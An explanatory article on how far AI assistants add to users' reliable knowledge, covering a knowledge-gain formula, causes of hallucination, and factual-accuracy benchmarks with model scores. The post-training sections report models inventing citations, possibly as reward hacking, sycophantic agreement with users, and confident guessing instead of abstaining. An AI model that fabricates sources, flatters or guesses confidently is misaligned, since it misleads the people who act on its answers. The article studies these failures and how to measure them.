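# Do AI assistants leave their users knowing more? Factual errors, biased choice of sources, and how both are measured

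## What would it mean for an assistant to add to someone's reliable knowledge?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about medicines, tax rules, history and the news, and often act on the answers. An assistant adds to someone's knowledge if that person ends up right about things they would otherwise have got wrong. This depends on how accurate the assistant is, how much the person already knew, and what they do with false answers.

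An assistant is built on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The model is trained on an enormous amount of text, which leaves traces of that text's facts in the model's internal numbers. This is how it can name Canberra as the capital of Australia without looking anything up. For other questions, the assistant first fetches documents, usually through a web search, and the model uses them to write its answer. Researchers call this retrieval. A single answer can combine facts from training and retrieval, and a reader cannot always tell which of the two a sentence came from.

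### The basic terms

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers describe asking a widely used chatbot for the title of a PhD dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their own number. They got three different titles, all wrong. (Some studies stretch the word to cover claims that the cited source does not back up, true or not.)

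Factual accuracy is the share of answers or claims that are true. If an assistant gives the opening years of twenty bridges and eighteen are correct, its accuracy on those questions is 90%.

An answer is supported if its cited source contains the same claim, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose an answer gives a museum's closing time as six o'clock and links to a page that lists only ticket prices. The time may well be right, but the citation doesn't support it. If the page does give six o'clock but the museum has since changed its hours, the answer is supported but false.

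Selection bias is a systematic difference between the sources an assistant uses and the evidence available. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement helps with sleep, and the assistant draws on three manufacturers' pages, each describing a real trial with a good result. Four other trials found no benefit, but the assistant mentions none of them. Every sentence in the answer is true, but the reader comes away thinking the evidence for the supplement is stronger than it is.

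Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she forecasts an 80% chance of rain, and the same test applies to an assistant's answers. Good calibration does not require high accuracy, since an assistant that is right half the time is well calibrated if it gives every answer 50% confidence.

The baseline is what the user would have believed without the assistant, whether from memory or from an ordinary web search. If someone would have said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, their baseline answer is wrong and an assistant could correct it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds on the same idea. It assumes that the experimenter has the person's prediction from before they saw the AI's recommendation, and so can compare the final result with what the person or the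 AI would have achieved alone.

### A formula for the gain

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a general version of this test well before chatbots. Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, judged practices of communication by whether, on average, they raise or lower their users' possession of truth. For assistants, net knowledge gain is the user's accuracy after consulting the assistant minus the baseline accuracy, and four numbers are enough for a first account of it:

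- *a* is the chance that the assistant is right.
- *b* is the chance that the user would have been right alone.
- *r* is the chance that the user adopts the assistant's answer when it is right and their own is wrong.
- *w* is the chance that the user adopts the assistant's answer when it is wrong and their own is right. This is overreliance, in the cases where it does damage.

We assume for now that the assistant's errors are independent of the user's, so it is no more likely to fail on questions the user finds hard. Each question falls into one of four cases.

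| User alone | Assistant | How often | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | *a*(1 − *b*) | Gain, with chance *r* |
| Right | Wrong | (1 − *a*)*b* | Loss, with chance *w* |
| Right | Right | *ab* | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | None |

Only the first two rows matter. The gain is how often the assistant corrects the user, minus how often it misleads them:

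gain = *a*·*r*·(1 − *b*) − (1 − *a*)·*w*·*b*

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent equation for the accuracy of people who receive AI advice. Subtracting the person's own accuracy from it gives the formula above.

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a user adopts its answer in 90% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. The first case is a user who knows little about the subject and would get 40% of questions right alone. Out of 1,000 questions, this user would get 600 wrong. The assistant is right on 540 of those, and the user accepts the correction on 486. On the 400 questions the user would get right, the assistant is wrong on 40, and the user follows it on 36. The net gain is 450 questions, which raises the user's accuracy from 40% to 85%.

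The same assistant, with 90% accuracy, leaves a user who would have been right 95% of the time slightly worse informed. Alone, this user would get 950 of 1,000 questions right and 50 wrong. With the assistant, they correct about 40 of the 50 errors. But the assistant also contradicts 95 of their right answers, and they give up about 85 of those. The net loss is 45 right answers, or 0.045 per question.

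When *r* and *w* are equal, the formula simplifies to *r*(*a* − *b*). A user who cannot tell good answers from bad ones gains only if the assistant is more accurate than they are, and following it more often makes the gain or loss bigger.

A user who can usually tell right corrections from wrong ones can benefit from an assistant less accurate than they are. Suppose the user is right 80% of the time and the assistant only 70%, but the user adopts 90% of its right corrections and just 10% of its wrong ones. This is plausible because recognising an answer is often easier than recalling it, as when someone hears a name they had forgotten. The right corrections add 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.126, to the user's accuracy, and the wrong ones subtract 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.024. The user ends up right about 90% of the time.

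In general, the user gains only if the ratio of *r* to *w* is greater than the user's odds of being right divided by the assistant's. A user who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, and an assistant that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so *r* must be more than about 2.1 times *w*. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets and found that people adopted 34% of the right advice that contradicted them and about 20% of the wrong advice, a ratio of 1.7. Their tasks were yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous, so these rates are a poor guide to how people treat a fluent paragraph from a chatbot.

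It is hard to tell whether people gain from an assistant just by measuring how often they follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Final accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only the wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only right ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a user's first answer already matches the AI's advice, nobody can infer from the outcome whether the user relied on the AI at all.

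### What the formula leaves out

The assumption of independent errors is the least realistic part. Models learn from text that people wrote, so a popular misconception may well turn up both in the user's head and in the assistant's answer. Shared errors make no difference to the average when *r* equals *w*, because each one removes one chance to correct the user and one chance to mislead them. But they hurt the discerning user. If the 80% user and the 70% assistant answer 100 questions, and all 20 of the user's errors fall among the assistant's 30, the assistant can't correct any of them. On the other ten questions it gets wrong, it contradicts a right answer, and the user gives in once. The user then loses one point, instead of the ten gained when errors were independent.

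Shared errors also create false confidence, which a count of right and wrong answers misses. If someone half believes a myth and the assistant repeats it, the table shows no change, yet the person may now be sure of it. Goldman accounts for this by using degrees of belief, so a rise in belief from 0.40 to 0.80 is a gain if the proposition is true and a loss if it is false. Scoring users this way requires asking them how sure they are before and after using the assistant.

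Two more outcomes are missing from both the table and the formula. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, lists all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision. In one of the missing outcomes, the user and the AI are both wrong but the user's final decision is right, perhaps because a bad answer prompted them to open the source and read it. In the other, both are right but the user's final decision is wrong.

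Many answers are also partly right and partly wrong. A short biography may contain ten claims, nine of them true. Checkers can score each claim separately, but a simple average gives every claim equal weight, even though a wrong dose in a paragraph about a medicine matters more than a wrong approval date. Scoring claims separately also doesn't address selection bias. In the sleep-supplement example, *a* is 1 for every claim and the user's conclusion is still wrong.

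The formula is easier to correct for abstention, where the assistant declines to answer. OpenAI sorts responses into accurate ones, errors and abstentions. A user who gets no answer stays at the baseline, so (1 − *a*) becomes the share of responses that are wrong. An assistant that replaces some of its errors with "I don't know" then does less harm at the same accuracy.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a study reports a gain or a loss. The user in the first worked case rose from 40% to 85%, measured against memory. If an ordinary web search would have got them to 95%, and they used the assistant instead, they are ten points worse off than they could have been. Comparing accuracy alone also leaves out time. If an assistant leaves a person exactly as accurate as an hour in the library would have, it scores zero against that baseline, even though it saved them most of an hour.

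### Why the source has to be reliable

An assistant's answer can be true by luck. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the guess is right and the user believes it, does the user now know the birthday?

Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, accept that in one everyday sense "know" means no more than "believe truly". They also recognise a stronger sense, which reliabilism tries to define. On their statement of the theory, a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and a reliable process produced the belief. A reliable process is one that mostly yields true beliefs. Most versions add a clause to exclude freak cases in which a well-founded belief is true only by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist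 Epistemology* (2008) lists perception, memory and good reasoning as reliable processes, and guesswork and wishful thinking as unreliable ones. How high the share of true beliefs must be is left vague, though it must surely be well above one half.

A positive net gain doesn't guarantee reliable knowledge. Suppose a user would be right on 10% of a set of obscure questions, the assistant is right on 50%, and the user adopts the assistant's answer in 90% of disagreements. The net gain is large, at 0.36, but the user is still wrong more often than right. By the reliabilist standard, the user doesn't know any of the answers, even the correct ones.

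Critics ask why a source's reliability should matter once the belief is true. Goldman and Olsson quote Linda Zagzebski, who says that if an espresso tastes good, it makes no difference that an unreliable machine made it. They reply that a reliable source is also likely to be right the next time. They imagine a driver heading for the Greek town of Larissa who has only a navigation system to guide them at two forks in the road. The system gives the right direction at the first fork. If it is reliable, the driver can expect the right direction at the second fork too. If the first direction was luck, they can't.

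This reply assumes that similar questions come up again, that the same method is still available, that people return to a method that seemed to work, and that a method reliable in one case is reliable in similar ones. For assistants, the last assumption is the weakest. A model may be very accurate on capital cities and very inaccurate on dissertation titles while sounding equally confident about both, so a user who has checked ten capitals has learned little about the titles. Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem. The process behind any belief can be described broadly ("asking an assistant") or narrowly ("asking an assistant without web search about an obscure person"), and each description has its own rate of success. A single accuracy figure for an assistant likewise depends on how broadly the process is described. Reliability also changes over time, and a company can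 replace the model behind an assistant without renaming the product.

Some philosophers think knowledge requires more than reliability. Laurence BonJour's counterexample, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. When this power gives him a belief about the President's whereabouts, he seems unjustified in holding it. Internalists conclude that a knower needs access to the grounds for a belief. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) sides with them and argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist criteria for knowledge but fail internalist ones.

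The reliabilist standard is more useful for measurement because it depends on frequencies that an experimenter can count. But the internalists have a point, which the formula reflects. A user with no access to the grounds for an answer has little basis for deciding whether to accept it, so *r* and *w* will tend to be close together. Whether that user gains then depends almost entirely on whether the assistant is right more often than they are.

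## Why do language models state false things with confidence?

Companies build the model behind an assistant in two stages, and both can contribute to false answers. The first stage, pretraining, is the next-word training described above. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but isn't yet an assistant. The second stage, post-training, adjusts that model to follow instructions, give helpful answers and avoid falsehoods.

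Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucination to both stages. They argue that pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible details, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward it for guessing. The paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, is the later version of the September 2025 preprint that described the wrong dissertation titles. OpenAI employed three of the preprint's four authors. For the new version, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer instead of "I don't know."

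### From classifying statements to generating them

The idea goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved that a model whose probabilities match its training text must produce some false statements about arbitrary facts. These are facts that no pattern predicts, such as a stranger's birthday. The paper found no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, which do follow a pattern. Its theorem did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know". The newer work covers both, and derives the result from a general link between generating statements and classifying them.

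Suppose someone has to sort plausible statements into valid and false ones. A language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The sorter accepts a statement if the probability is above a cutoff and rejects it otherwise. Now test this classifier on a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on this test. In symbols:

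err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here *err* is the chance that the model generates a false statement, and *err_iiv* (for "is it valid") is the classifier's error rate. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false, respectively, and the cutoff is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and those statements' share of the training text.

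The proof considers the two ways in which the classifier can fail:

- It accepts a false statement. The model must then give that statement a probability above 1/|E|. In the test, each false statement has a share of only 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as it turns up there.
- It rejects a valid statement. The model has then given too little probability to something that the training text contains. If δ is small, the model still puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the text does. Valid statements down there can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest must be on false ones.

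If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, nothing in the text favors any date, so the model gives each of the 365 possible statements of that birthday a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all 365 statements, including the true one. It gets the valid half of the test wrong, which makes its error rate 1/2. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

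Language models also learn their confident tone from their training text. Text about birthdays normally just gives the date, so a model learns to do the same, and it states a made-up date in the same words as a remembered one.

The argument holds only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would reduce the penalty, so training would not yet have settled. OpenAI also points to GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs, then made it less well calibrated.

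### The share of facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, to estimate how often a base model will lack the answer. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of encountering something not yet seen. Suppose the training text has 1,000 statements of someone's birthday. Of these, 800 are about well-known people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, and 200 give birthdays that appear only once, perhaps in obituaries. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text won't contain that birthday. So there is also roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday from the same kind of source belongs to someone whose birthday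 is not in the text. A model that faces questions in these proportions will lack the answer about a fifth of the time.

The errors in this argument occur on facts missing from the training text, and the singletons, facts that appear in it once, are used only to estimate how many are missing. In the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, but still errs at about the singleton rate. Their construction also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. The model gives that answer to a question as often as it appears in the text, but no more often when the model can't answer the question.

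The 20% figure is a simplification. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *sr* is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, before subtracting δ. With 100 million it is about 18%.

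*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination in practice. It focused on the direction of the relationship because the exact coefficients varied a lot with the model and the data. The singleton rate is therefore better at predicting which kinds of fact models will get wrong than how many errors a particular model will make. For example, it predicts few errors on national capitals, which appear constantly in training text, and models rarely get those wrong.

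This explanation works much less well for references to books and articles. Publications tend to get several mentions, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models store such details less reliably than a database built from the same text would. Their bound allows for this, since a poor model also makes a poor classifier, but rarity then no longer explains the errors.

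Letter counting is another failure of this type. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Models process text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, so they don't have direct access to individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Models also copy some errors from their training text. The theorem assumes that this text is error-free, so copied errors should push the real error rate above the bound.

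### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it lacks an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, so even the 1-in-365 birthday guess scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

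A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how ranking models by accuracy alone can hide their errors. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Both left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

An old remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold *t*, between 0 and 1, and score responses as follows:

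- 1 for a right answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer

For a model that is right with probability *p*, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence is above the threshold *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula yields 3, as does the *Nature* version.) At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, so the model scores higher by abstaining. Under this rule, GPT-5-mini's results would earn about −0.46 per question and o4-mini's about −2.10. The ranking reverses, and both models score worse than one that always answers "I don't know".

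### Open rubrics

The right penalty for an error depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If a test doesn't state its penalty, the tester's choice of penalty may decide whether a model that often abstains scores better than one that often guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" evaluation, which states the scoring rule in the question itself. A good model should guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more as the penalty rises. They want developers to apply this to mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if all the prominent benchmarks reward guessing.

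They tried the idea on four models in February 2026, using SimpleQA and a simple filter against hallucination. With the filter, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score per question with and without the filter.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no filter | Ordinary accuracy, filter | Open rubric, penalty 1, no filter | Open rubric, penalty 1, filter |
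|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The filter cut errors in every model, but it also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under the open rubric, the filter raised every score. Stating the penalty helped even without the filter. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question stated the rule and 0.05 when it didn't.

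But the models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment also did not train a model on open rubrics. It shows that the choice of score can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing higher accuracy scores. That part of the argument rests on the reasonable claim that developers choose data and models by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical weakness in the proposal, since real users rarely say how confident they want the assistant to be.

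### Is hallucination inevitable?

The bound applies to base models and depends on simplifying assumptions. One is that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. They say that error rates may be even higher when this assumption fails. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 theorem gives no useful bound once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds a further assumption about how probability is spread over the facts.

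A system that may abstain need not hallucinate at all. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers questions from a database, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The example shows that hallucination is not strictly inevitable, but such a program would make a poor general assistant. Avoiding falsehoods is harder when a system must answer a wide range of questions. OpenAI cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Web search helps with missing facts, but the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

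The bound implies that a model without errors must have a large δ, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved assistant should be "poorly calibrated" in this sense. Their δ compares the model's probabilities with the training text, so an assistant can have a large δ and still state confidence that matches its accuracy. It might, for example, say "I don't know" where the text would give a date.

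*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation altogether. It argues that a model only computes the next word and never chooses between answering and abstaining, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't remove the need to generate something. Models do work by computing the next word, but "I don't know" is also a sequence of words, and training can make it more or less likely. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered under the ordinary wording, and 1.5% when the wording specified no penalty for errors.

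The stronger version of the objection is that a model can abstain on the right questions only if something inside it differs between the facts it has learned and those it hasn't. There is evidence of such a difference. OpenAI cites work, including a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, that found a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) carry information about whether its answer will be correct. The two-answer filter uses a related signal in the model's answers, since invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. Neither signal is perfect. For example, a model may give the same wrong answer twice, and the filter then lets it through.

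### Training on human approval

Like benchmarks, reinforcement learning from human feedback can push models to guess. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant is trained to score well with that model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this passes on a human bias, because the people comparing answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* says the same training also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Sycophancy would cause errors even on facts the model has learned.

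However, OpenAI lists human-feedback training among the methods that have reduced hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both findings can be true if people are good at recognising familiar myths but rarely check obscure dates or references.

Invented references are a good test because they look real to anyone who doesn't look them up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not, overall, in the base models, and a request for a longer answer did not explain the difference. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information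 about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mostly because that output contained more citations.

This looks like the result of training in which answers are scored by a judge who counts the sources without opening them. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. Another explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so they supply references on request whether or not they have any. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward is to blame is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

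### Does training on reasoning make it worse?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that typically rewards a correct final answer. This works well for mathematics and code, but its effect on factual questions is less clear. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, and reports that reinforcement learning makes them less likely to decline to answer, even when a question is unanswerable. It says the effect of a complete post-training process is still debated.

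The order and mix of training methods seem to affect how accurately a model answers factual questions. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) reviews a comparison of 12 pairs of systems on two sets of such questions. All four pairs that combined training on worked examples with reinforcement learning improved on both sets, while the three that used reinforcement learning alone got worse on one, a trivia test. Because the data, rewards and training methods all varied together, the comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause. The review also cites a finding that letting a single model compute for longer increases the number of facts it recalls, which suggests any harm comes from the training rather than from thinking at length.

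Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, identify one way the training could do harm. A model may write something false in its reasoning, such as that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then correct itself and give the right final answer. A reward that depends only on the final answer reinforces the whole text, including the false part. They trained six open models on factual questions, collected false statements from reasoning that ended in a right answer, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. Later in training, the models picked the false statement more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points. The rise was 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set, which earned no reward.

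The effect was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the statement. It was strongest on the hardest training questions, and the models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the false facts, by 7.23% on average. That fits the claim that rewarding only right answers discourages "I don't know", and here the reward acted during training rather than through a leaderboard. Picking a false option from a list is easier than volunteering it, so the 4.83 points are not a rate of hallucination in ordinary use. However, the models' probability of generating the rewarded falsehoods also rose.

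## How is factual accuracy tested, and how do current models score?

The main evidence on how often models are wrong comes from the same benchmarks that reward guessing. Most follow one of three designs. Testers ask short questions with one right answer, ask such questions and subtract points for errors, or split long answers into atomic claims (single assertions) and check each one.

### Short questions with one answer

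*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA. Paid annotators wrote questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails this requirement because both the city and the law firm are correct, but asking which city they met in passes. The annotator linked a page that supported the answer, then checked the responses of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the responses was wrong, the annotator had to write a new question. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept it only if the two answers agreed. One of the 4,326 remaining questions asks whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

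A grading model compares each response with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The best model in the original results, o1-preview, got 42.7% right. GPT-4o-mini attempted nearly everything and got 90.5% wrong.

Wei and colleagues summarized each model's performance in one number, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With C right answers, A attempts and N questions, this simplifies to 2C/(N + A). One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model with an F-score of 38% gains on average from any guess that is more than 19% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

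In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to correct other faults in SimpleQA. The original contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example, probably because annotators had an incentive to write many similar questions quickly. The team removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source page, and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. They also balanced the topics and types of answer, which left 1,218 questions. They then removed 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and corrected some of the remaining answers. Finally, they dropped the easiest questions to reach 1,000.

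They also changed how numbers are graded. Under the old rule, an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was marked wrong because the key listed 2,111,578. The new key gives an acceptable range for each number, about 5% either way for very large quantities and 1% for medium ones, though small counts still have to be exact.

Three of the models they tested in 2025 show how much the willingness to answer matters:

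| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |

Claude Opus 4 has by far the lowest accuracy, but when it did answer, it was right about as often as GPT-5, and it made far fewer errors in total. It presumably answered the questions it found easiest, so the similar figures in the last column don't mean that the two models know the same amount.

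All these results come from models working from memory. Haas and colleagues found that scores became nearly perfect once the models could use tools such as web search. Their benchmark therefore measures what a model has stored, and is a poor guide to an assistant that looks things up. (Testers have nevertheless put SimpleQA questions to Google's AI Overviews, which do use the web.)

### Subtracting points for wrong answers

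AA-Omniscience builds the penalty into its main score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous and easy ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

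The model under test has no search. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into four groups. When the question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the key says 24.8, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. With *c* right, *p* partly right, *i* wrong and *a* abstained, the three measures are:

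- accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)
- index = 100·(*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions the model got right. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70%. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 684 right. It gives wrong answers to 70% of the other 316, or 221 questions, so about 22% of all its responses are wrong. The remaining 95 are partly right answers or abstentions. The index is (684 − 221)/10, or about 46.

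Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has the highest accuracy of any model on Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answers 68% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and its index of 46 is the difference between the two.

A much weaker model can be wrong just as often and still have a far lower hallucination rate. In the launch results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84% of questions, which is again about 22% of all questions. The questions have changed since then, so these results can't be used to compare the two models' abilities, but they show that a hallucination rate means little without the accuracy.

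The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the model in the worked example gave right answers to 50 of the questions where it used to say "I don't know", it would still make 221 errors, but now out of 266 questions not answered correctly, so its hallucination rate would rise from 70% to 83%. Conversely, a model can get a very low rate by refusing almost everything. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably could answer few of the questions correctly and declined to guess.

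### Who leads, and in what sense

Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google, has the highest index on version 1.1, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures imply an accuracy of about 59%. The comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 looks like this, with the shares worked out from the figures that Artificial Analysis publishes:

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
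|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding, and rounding also explains the 69% where the worked example had 70%.)

Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 4%. Its index is not among the top three, so it is at most 46, which puts its accuracy below about 49%. Between 2% and 4% of its responses are wrong, and it often gives no answer.

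Suppose a user believes whatever the assistant states and falls back on their own answer when it abstains. By the formula for net knowledge gain, Fable 5.1 would leave them knowing more if they would have got fewer than about 35% of the questions right alone, and Carbon would if they would have done better than that. Few people could answer a third of these specialised questions from memory, so the formula favours Fable. But it counts someone who had no idea and now believes something false as no worse off. If a new false belief does as much harm as a new true one does good, the index is the better measure for this user, and Carbon does better on it.

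Scores on the index have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining from every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 43, still on the original version of the benchmark.

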